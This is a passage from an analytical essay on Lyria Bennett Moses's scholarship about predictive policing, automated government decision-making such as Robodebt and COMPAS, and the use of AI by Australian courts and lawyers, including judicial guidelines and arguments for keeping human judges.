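Many of the early programs have since closed. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, after its inspector general found too little data to show that the software worked, according to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*. Chicago stopped scoring individuals in 2019. A 2023 analysis compared about 23,600 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with reported crimes and found that they almost never matched. The European Union now bans systems that predict individual offending by profiling people. But at a National Academies workshop,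 the legal scholar Andrew Ferguson said that predictive analytics were now a common part of everyday police systems, which makes them harder to evaluate separately.

Australian police were slower to adopt algorithms. Sarre and Livings (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Administration of Criminal Justice*, found little evidence of wholesale change, though Queensland was trialling an algorithm that flagged high-risk domestic violence offenders, with humans deciding whether to intervene. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Assessing the viability and utility of predictive policing in Australia* tested two algorithms on Queensland property crime. Both forecast crime as well as or better than mapping past crimes did, and used less data. The test did not examine whether police could use the forecasts to prevent crime.

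### Studying the people who produce intelligence

In 2014 the Australian government invested A$25 million in the Data to Decisions Cooperative Research Centre to develop data tools for defence and national security. Bennett Moses and Chan became key researchers there, so they were studying security agencies as part of a body set up to equip those agencies. They disclosed this connection in their 2014 article.

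In *Making Sense of Big Data for Security* (2017), Chan and Bennett Moses examined how Australian law enforcement and security agents imagined the value of big data. They drew on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who attributed people's behaviour partly to their ingrained habits and their position among rivals. On this view, a new tool changes an agency only as far as those habits and rivalries allow. They contrasted the White House's claim that big data could substantially strengthen national security with the researcher Kate Crawford's point that big data also makes the people doing the surveillance anxious. An agency can always fear that it has missed something, however much data it collects.

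An article from the same project, *BD use by law enforcement and intelligence in the national security space*, describes the benefits, risks and challenges that people saw in using big data to predict, investigate and disrupt crime. Both articles are better evidence of what people in the field hoped for and feared than of whether the tools worked.

*Datafication and the practice of intelligence production* (Chan, Sanders and colleagues, 2022) is a later study of crime and intelligence practitioners in selected police services in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States. It examines how "datafication", the turning of more and more of social life into data, affects what police accept as knowledge. It uses three models from Sheila Jasanoff, an American scholar of science and society. In these models, people may treat knowledge as authoritative because it is a detached "view from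 nowhere", a "view from everywhere" that pools many sources, or a "view from somewhere" that depends on local experience. In a police service, these might be a crime statistic, a file compiled by several agencies, and what an officer knows about one street. The study was exploratory, so it cannot show how common each view is across police forces.

In 2020 Bennett Moses used information sharing between law enforcement agencies as a case study in what she called "conceptual confusion" about who owns information. Australian law does not generally treat information as property, so an agency that refuses to share a file because it believes it owns the contents may be overlooking the rules that do apply, such as those on secrecy and privacy.

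UNSW's *Select Publications* lists two further studies from 2023. With Holly Blackmore, Sarah Logan and Chan, she studied what Australians think about government surveillance of social media, which bears on whether such surveillance fits the community's values. In a solo article, she described the oversight of police intelligence as "a complex web" and asked whether it was enough. Oversight can be inadequate even with many overseers, because a complaints body, a court and a privacy regulator may each see only one part of an intelligence system.

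### Written rules, learned rules and the rule of law

Police forecasts usually influence a decision that an officer still makes, but government agencies often let a computer make all or part of the decision. In *The Rule of Law and Automation of Government Decision-Making* (2019), Zalnieriute, Bennett Moses and Williams distinguish systems that follow rules written in advance from those that derive rules from past data. Huggins (2021) adopts this distinction in an article on Australian administrative law.

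They measure both kinds of system against the rule of law, the principle that officials exercise power under laws that are known, consistent and applied equally, and that people can challenge those officials. In a later chapter, *Automating government decision-making*, Zalnieriute, Bennett Moses and Williams (2021) say they chose this standard because countries around the world accept it as a guide to how governments should act. They focus on transparency and accountability, predictability and consistency, and equality before the law.

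The 2019 article applies these values to student aid in Sweden, criminal risk scores in the United States, social credit in China and welfare debts in Australia. Sweden is the most encouraging case. Its student aid agency automates decisions using rules from published law, which a computer applies more consistently than a large staff would. Students who disagree with a decision can appeal and cite the rule.

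The American example is COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis could not find out how the program had weighed the facts about him because its maker treated this as a trade secret. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence. The court allowed judges to consider the scores but not to let them determine a sentence, and it required written warnings about the scores' limits.

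COMPAS also raises a hard question about equality. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined scores from a Florida county. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated 45 per cent of black defendants but only 23 per cent of white defendants as higher risk. The company replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both could be right, because when two groups have different recorded rates of reoffending, an imperfect score cannot have both the same meaning and the same error rates for each. Someone has to choose which kind of equality matters more, and keeping the formula secret hides that choice.

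China's social credit system is a collection of blacklists and local schemes. One national list stops people who defy court judgments from buying plane tickets, while the city of Rongcheng has scored residents for good and bad conduct. Clear rules can make penalties predictable, but they do little to protect people from a government that can punish almost anything. The system also undermines equality when it penalises people in one part of life for a lapse in another.

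### Robodebt

Robodebt was the Australian government's attempt to recover welfare overpayments by comparing what people had told the welfare agency with their tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records generally gave a total for a longer period, often a year. The system divided that total evenly across the fortnights and treated the average as what the person had earned in each one.

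In a simplified example, a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $100. A woman earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims the benefit for 13 fortnights. She has no other income in that time, so she is entitled to the full $6,500 she receives. Averaging spreads her wages over all 26 fortnights of the year, which gives $1,000 for each. At that income she would be entitled to only $50 a fortnight, so the system claims back $450 for each of the 13 fortnights, a total of $5,850 that she does not owe.

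Staff used to investigate such mismatches before raising a debt. From 2016, recipients had to disprove them, sometimes with payslips that were years old. If recipients did not reply, the system used the average. Cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. According to Ng (2025), in *Robogovt*, the faulty method inflated the debts of more than 600,000 people.

The scheme failed on every value in the 2019 article. The letters did not properly explain the averaging, so people could not see what to challenge. The scheme was consistent only in that it applied the same wrong formula to everyone. Nobody could have predicted the result from the statute. People with irregular work, who were often poor, were the most likely to receive a false debt.

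In November 2019, months after the article appeared, the government conceded in a case brought by Deanna Amato that the average was not sufficient evidence of a debt. It settled a class action, *Prygodicz*, in 2021, and a royal commission followed. In February 2023 the UNSW Allens Hub and the Australasian Society for Computers and Law gave the commission expert advice on automation in government (*Submission*, 2023).

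People had thought about the risks of computer-assisted decisions before Robodebt. According to *Computer says no* (2017), Australia's Administrative Review Council published 27 best-practice principles for such decisions in 2004, but they were only advice.

In *The Rule of Law "By Design"?* (2021), Zalnieriute, Bennett Moses and Williams considered building rule-of-law values into the systems themselves. Designers can make a program record each step it takes, show people the data it used and refer doubtful cases to an official. These features would have exposed Robodebt's averaging sooner, but they could not have made it lawful, because the error was in what the government had decided to count as evidence.

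### Reasons, and decisions that no one made

Australian administrative law already gives many people a right to reasons. Under the main federal statute on judicial review, a person can ask for the findings of fact, the evidence and the reasons behind a decision. In 2020 Bennett Moses and Edward Santow, then Australia's Human Rights Commissioner, argued for a right to reasons to help keep officials accountable for decisions they make using AI.

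A technical explanation of a program may not be enough to justify a decision based on its results. Bennett Moses and Chan pointed out in 2014 that a prisoner can understand being refused parole because of a history of violent crime. Telling the prisoner that people with certain characteristics tend to reoffend does not justify the decision in the same way, unless the prisoner can see why those characteristics matter. If an agency has to give proper reasons, it cannot safely use a program whose results nobody there can justify.

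Automation can even make it unclear whether there is a decision to give reasons for. In *Pintarich* (2018), a tax officer used a computer template to generate a letter that appeared to let a taxpayer settle a debt for a lump sum. A majority of a federal appeal court held that the tax office had made no such decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching it.

When Parliament lets computers make decisions, it usually treats their output as an official's decision. Section 7C of the Therapeutic Goods Act, which regulates medicines and medical devices, lets the head of the health department arrange for computer programs to make decisions under the Act, and treats each result as the department head's own decision. Statutes like this prompted Bennett Moses and her co-signatories to call for compulsory testing and explanations in 2023.

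Deeming helps the person affected by giving them a decision to challenge. But the official whom the law names as the decision-maker may never have seen the case. If the person asks for reasons, the official may only be able to say that the program produced the result.

### Human officials are opaque too

Two officials may treat the same case differently, and Bennett Moses and Chan accept that human reasoning, too, is opaque and sometimes discriminatory. But they argue that the law deals with this by making people answer for their decisions. They think having to give reasons reduces prejudice, though it does not prevent it. An official who relies on a program that somebody else designed, however, can pass the responsibility on.

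This is a good argument against letting officials use software to avoid accountability, but a weaker one for preferring human decisions. Officials can write respectable reasons for a choice they made on other grounds. A program can be easier to test, because an auditor can run it on thousands of invented cases, changing only the applicant's sex or postcode, which no one could do with an official. That advantage disappears if the agency or the seller refuses access. Zalnieriute and colleagues also conclude that automation can both strengthen and weaken the rule of law. A fair comparison is between the particular program and the way officials actually decided such cases before.

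### Reform by late 2026

The royal commission reported in July 2023 and recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on one in late 2024. In November 2025, AUSPUBLAW's *Regulating Automated Government Decision-Making* noted that Australia still had no dedicated legislation on automated government decisions. The duties that Albanese announced a year later are for companies that build frontier models and would not have applied to Robodebt.

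A narrower change is due on 10 December 2026, when 2024 amendments to the Privacy Act will start requiring federal agencies and many businesses to say in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their computer programs use in decisions that could significantly affect people. This will help people discover that a program was involved, but will not entitle them to an explanation of the decision in their own case.

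## What role does she see for AI in courts and legal work?

People can often challenge an unfair automated decision in a court or tribunal, but courts and tribunals now use AI too. Bennett Moses accepts that judges already use it to find cases and tidy their prose, and she thinks the merits of any further use depend on the task. But she wants a human judge to decide each case, however capable AI becomes.

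### A guide for judges

*AI Decision-Making and the Courts* (2022) explains AI to judges, tribunal members and court administrators and sets out what they should ask before using it. Bell, Bennett Moses, Michael Legg, Jacob Silove and Monika Zalnieriute wrote the guide for the Australasian Institute of Judicial Administration (AIJA), a research and education body whose members include judges and whose funders include the Australian and New Zealand governments.

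The authors updated the guide in December 2023 to add advice on generative AI such as ChatGPT, according to UNSW Allens Hub's *Updated report for the AIJA on the use of AI in courts*, and the AIJA moved it online in 2024. Bell, Bennett Moses and colleagues (2026), now including Vicki McNamara, updated it again, mainly revising the chapters on AI tools and their uses in court.

The guide covers tools ranging from expert systems to machine learning, with uses from electronic filing and sorting new cases to sentencing. It then discusses how each use affects the values that courts are supposed to uphold. In the web version of AIJA's *AI Decision-Making and the Courts* (2024), these values include efficiency, access to justice, procedural fairness (giving each side a fair hearing), open justice (courts working in public view), accountability, independence, impartiality and equality before the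 law.

The guide's structure follows "Not a Single Singularity" (2020), a chapter in which Bennett Moses objected to ranking humans and machines on a single scale of intelligence. She measures AI on three scales instead. "Can we?" concerns what AI as a field can do, "do we?" how well the available tools do a defined job, and "should we?" whether using them would be appropriate. In Bennett Moses (2024), *Artificial intelligence*, she says that people get excited about "can we?" and worried about "should we?", but that most problems in practice come from a badly thought-out purpose or poor implementation.

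### One tool put to the test

Suppose a tribunal has a backlog of tenancy disputes and wants a program to read new applications and sort them into urgent and ordinary queues. The guide's first question is what problem this solves. The program will help if urgent cases wait because staff take days to open them. But if the tribunal has too few members, it will only change the order in which cases are heard.

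The tribunal also has to check whether the law allows a program to do the sorting, consult tenants and landlords, and compare the program's choices with those of experienced staff. Some applicants, such as a tenant whose landlord has changed the locks, can't wait six weeks.

Assessing the program against the judicial values reveals further risks. The program should make the tribunal more efficient, and faster hearings improve access to justice, but not for someone it wrongly puts in the slow queue. In past cases, urgent applications may usually have been well written because lawyers wrote them. If the program was trained on those cases, it could treat good writing as a sign of urgency and delay tenants who write poor English.

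Equality before the law requires the tribunal to test for this and to decide what counts as equal treatment. Bennett Moses told a 2025 forum that computer scientists have produced more than 30 definitions of fairness, which cannot all be met at once, according to the transcript by Croucher, Bennett and colleagues (2026), *Panel Session 1*.

For procedural fairness, the tribunal could tell applicants which queue they are in and let them ask a staff member to move them. For accountability, it could name an official with the power to correct the program. Justice would be less open if the seller kept the program's workings secret, and the tribunal would be less independent if a government department that is also a public housing landlord controlled the settings. A program with a few published rules, such as marking every lockout as urgent, would be cruder but would avoid several of these problems.

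The authors raise questions about most tools without judging them, because so much depends on a tool's purpose, method and test results. But they conclude that having AI make the judicial decision itself would deny procedural fairness, according to Raftery (2023), writing for the US National Center for State Courts.

Questions are probably better than rules for tools that change quickly, but a court has to know enough to answer them. Bennett Moses herself says legal AI projects often perform poorly, in part because the lawyers who commission them lack expertise.

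### What language models can do

Some objections to AI judges depend on the quality of the software. In her 2024 paper, Bennett Moses noted that generative AI makes kinds of mistakes that people rarely make. She also published "Stochastic Judges: The Limits of Large Language Models" that year. The title echoes "stochastic parrots", a phrase critics coined in 2021 for language models that string likely words together without understanding them.

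Two judges on the 2025 panel with her had encountered such mistakes. Annabelle Bennett, a retired Federal Court judge, asked ChatGPT about the former chief justice Garfield Barwick, and it misidentified the university where he had been chancellor. It accepted her correction but made the same mistake a few days later. Justice Melissa Perry said that a consulting firm had used AI to prepare a report for government, and that the report cited a nonexistent article under her name.

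Claims about what AI gets wrong go out of date quickly. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, in *Silicon Formalism* (2026), gave the language model GPT-5 a car accident case that 61 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so about half the time. This was a written exercise with a known answer, so it did not test whether a model can manage a hearing or tell which witness is lying. But the result weakens any argument for human judges that depends on their applying the law more accurately.

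The result makes another of Bennett Moses's worries more serious, one she illustrates in UNSW's *AI Insider* (2026) with *Mabo*, the 1992 case in which Australia's High Court first recognised Indigenous people's title to their land. The judges rethought the law instead of following earlier precedent, which she calls an act of "some measure of creativity". A program that always followed precedent would have reached what she considers the worse outcome.

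Software could still propose such a change. A lawyer can ask a language model for the best argument against a precedent, and it will produce one. It is harder to decide who should have the authority to accept that argument and change the law for everyone.

She has two other concerns that better software might not remove. A model's decisions could each look plausible and still share a bias that comes from patterns in old data or the commercial aims of the company that built it. Judges could also lose the skill of judging if they only edited AI-written drafts. That danger could grow as the drafts improved, because judges would find fewer reasons to change them.

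### What judging is

Bennett Moses supposes that AI could write judgments indistinguishable from a human judge's, and asks what reasons would remain for keeping human judges. The Canadian law professor Benjamin Alarie has argued that replacing judges would then be reasonable. Many people reply that litigants need someone who can empathise. Perry takes a similar view, citing interviews in which litigants' confidence in the courts depended on feeling heard, not necessarily on winning. She asks whether a fraud victim who read a statement to a robot judge would feel that anyone had listened.

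Bennett Moses thinks empathy matters most in trials and only partly explains why judges should be human, since many judges in higher courts would rather be assessed on their legal reasoning. Her own answer is that a judge exercises judgment, which is different from predicting a result or simulating the text of a decision. She compares this to an election. Even if polls became almost perfectly accurate, a country would not cancel the vote and appoint whoever was ahead, because what matters is that voters make the choice.

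The comparison with elections shows that it can matter who makes a decision and how, but getting the right answer counts for more in court. An appeal court can overturn a judge who gets the law wrong, while nobody annuls an election because the voters chose badly. Someone who lost a home because a judge misread a statute might reasonably have preferred an accurate program.

Bennett Moses then imagines an engineered copy of a judge's brain and assumes that it could exercise judgment. She still has three concerns:

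- People might not accept the copy as a legitimate judge.
- Its morality might not keep up with the community's. An eighteenth-century judge could learn new legal doctrine, but might never recognise women and non-white people as his equals.
- It would not be subject to the law in the way people are. A human judge who committed the same crime as the defendant could face the same sentence, and knowing this discourages arbitrary decisions. Prison or a damages award would not mean the same thing to a machine.

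Better AI could ease the first two concerns. People might come to trust it, and developers could update its values, though someone would have to decide which moral changes it should follow. The third would remain. Bennett Moses said in 2026 that even if AI's decisions looked perfect and everyone approved of it, handing judging to AI would violate the rule of law.

This third argument has a weakness, because human judges are not always subject to the laws they apply. A judge who is an Australian citizen can decide whether the government may deport someone without ever facing deportation. Being subject to the same law is also only one of several restraints on judges, and others, such as appeals and published reasons, could restrain a program too. Her argument therefore seems stronger against replacing the whole judiciary than against automating one narrow type of case.

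*All Rise for the Honourable Robot Judge?* (2023) discusses which cases a computer could decide. Simon Chesterman wrote the main article, and Bennett Moses and Pagallo each wrote a reply. Chesterman argues that the authority of law depends on being able to attribute a decision to someone who can weigh uncertain values and answer for the result.

Bennett Moses's response describes a law that a program could apply. Carmakers would be liable for a crash if, and only if, they had failed to program the car to obey traffic law, keep an audit log and receive prompt fixes for known bugs. A computer could check all of this, but it would have more difficulty deciding whether someone had acted "reasonably". The law would still require judgment, but Parliament would have exercised it in advance when it chose the test. Perry warns that governments attracted by the savings may write laws that computers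 can apply, leaving officials less room to deal fairly with unusual cases.

Ugo Pagallo, an Italian legal philosopher, would automate more. He points out that people also decide many routine matters by habit, and he would let machines settle plain cases, which are common in areas such as tax and traffic law. Anyone affected could ask for a human to intervene, and humans would decide which cases were plain.

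### Human judges and access to justice

In the July 2023 submission from the UNSW Allens Hub, Bennett Moses and her co-signatories said that formal dispute resolution "should continue to rely on human judges and juries". They gave this as a possible example of an area where the government should ban AI as the main decision-maker. Satterthwaite (2025), the UN expert on the independence of judges and lawyers, likewise concluded that the right to an independent tribunal requires access to a human judge. Australia's constitution may require this too. Annabelle Bennett told the 2025 forum that a federal judge who let AI decide a case would be improperly delegating judicial power.

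The best argument for automation is that many people never get a judge's decision, because a lawyer would cost more than their claim is worth. For someone disputing a $200 purchase, the only realistic choice may be between a program's decision and none. Online systems already help eBay's customers settle tens of millions of disputes a year.

The word "formal" in the 2023 submission seems to allow such systems, since a company's complaints process isn't a court. Unhappy customers could still sue afterwards. But if they can't afford to, the program's answer is final in practice, and a right to a human judge doesn't protect them.

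### Australian court rules on generative AI

Australian courts have no single set of rules on generative AI, and Victoria's approach draws directly on the AIJA guide. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*, the Supreme Court of Victoria's guidelines for litigants refer to the guide and say that the court does not currently use AI to decide cases or prepare reasons. The County Court adopted the same guidelines, and the state's main tribunal was still drafting its own when the commission wrote. The commission also used the guide's judicial values as a basis for the eight principles it proposed in *Principles for responsible and fair use of AI in courts and tribunals*.

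The Supreme Court of Victoria says it does not use AI in decisions because AI "does not engage in a reasoning process". This claim about the technology becomes harder to defend as models improve. Bennett Moses's argument that a judge should be subject to the same law as everyone else would give the court a more durable reason.

New South Wales adopted stricter rules in February 2025. Its Supreme Court barred lawyers from using generative AI to write affidavits and witness statements, which should contain what the witness personally knows. Lawyers who used it for written submissions had to check that every case they cited was real. In its guidelines for judges, the court told them not to use generative AI to write reasons or analyse evidence.

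Bennett Moses usually asks what a rule should target, and that question applies here too. A lawyer can put words in a witness's mouth without AI, so a rule that statements must reflect the witness's own knowledge would cover more of the problem than a ban on a particular kind of tool. Such a ban is useful mainly because lawyers can easily tell what it forbids.

### Equal rules for lawyers and software companies

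In an April 2022 submission from the UNSW Allens Hub, Bennett Moses and her co-signatories argued that software that provides legal services should be subject to similar rules and liability whether a lawyer or another business offers it. Australian regulators mainly control legal services by disciplining lawyers and taking action against unqualified people who practise law. The signatories thought this left lawyers unsure which tools they could use and gave customers of other providers too little protection.

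They gave the example of a not-for-profit legal centre that wanted to offer legal information through an expert system but worried that this could endanger its practising certificate. A software company does not face that risk because it has no certificate. If only lawyers have professional duties, they compete at a disadvantage and have less reason to keep accepting those duties.

The submission acknowledges the argument that technology from non-lawyers may be the only workable way to help people who can't afford a lawyer. It also says that letting those people simply choose the cheapest service is a problem, because they may be the least able to tell good advice from bad and the most dependent on whatever they can afford. Clients can struggle to judge a lawyer's advice too, but a lawyer has professional obligations to them.

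Two of the signatories, Felicity Bell and Justine Rogers, had set out three options for regulators. Regulators could keep the current rules, perhaps while deregulating legal services further. They could rely on the rules governments make for AI or for people who work in technology. Or they could extend legal regulation from individual lawyers to whole organisations. The last option fits the case for equal treatment best, because a regulator could hold a software company responsible without having to identify a lawyer who works there.

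However, equal treatment cannot mean identical duties. A lawyer's duty to the court, for example, makes little sense for a company whose customers file their own documents. General-purpose chatbots are even harder to regulate, because many people ask them legal questions although their makers don't sell them as legal services. A rule for "legal technology" could therefore miss one of the most widely used sources of automated legal help. A rule covering legal advice given by any means would fit Bennett Moses's wider theory better.

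### What lawyers need to learn

UNSW lists two works by Bennett Moses on education: "The Need for Lawyers" (2018), a chapter in a book on the future of Australian legal education, and "Education in an Era of Convergence" (2024), an article in a computational law journal. In her 2024 paper on judging, she treats legal education as part of the solution to badly planned AI projects, citing legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt's work on teaching lawyers about computational law. The 2023 submission also stresses teaching people to think critically about what AI can and cannot do.

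Lawyers who choose these tools need to be able to define a purpose and understand a test result, but they don't necessarily need to learn to write software. They also need to know the law well enough to notice when the software is wrong. Annabelle Bennett caught ChatGPT's mistake about Barwick only because she already knew where he had been chancellor. A graduate checking a machine's summary of a case needs the same kind of knowledge, which is a good reason for law students to keep reading whole judgments even when software can summarise them.
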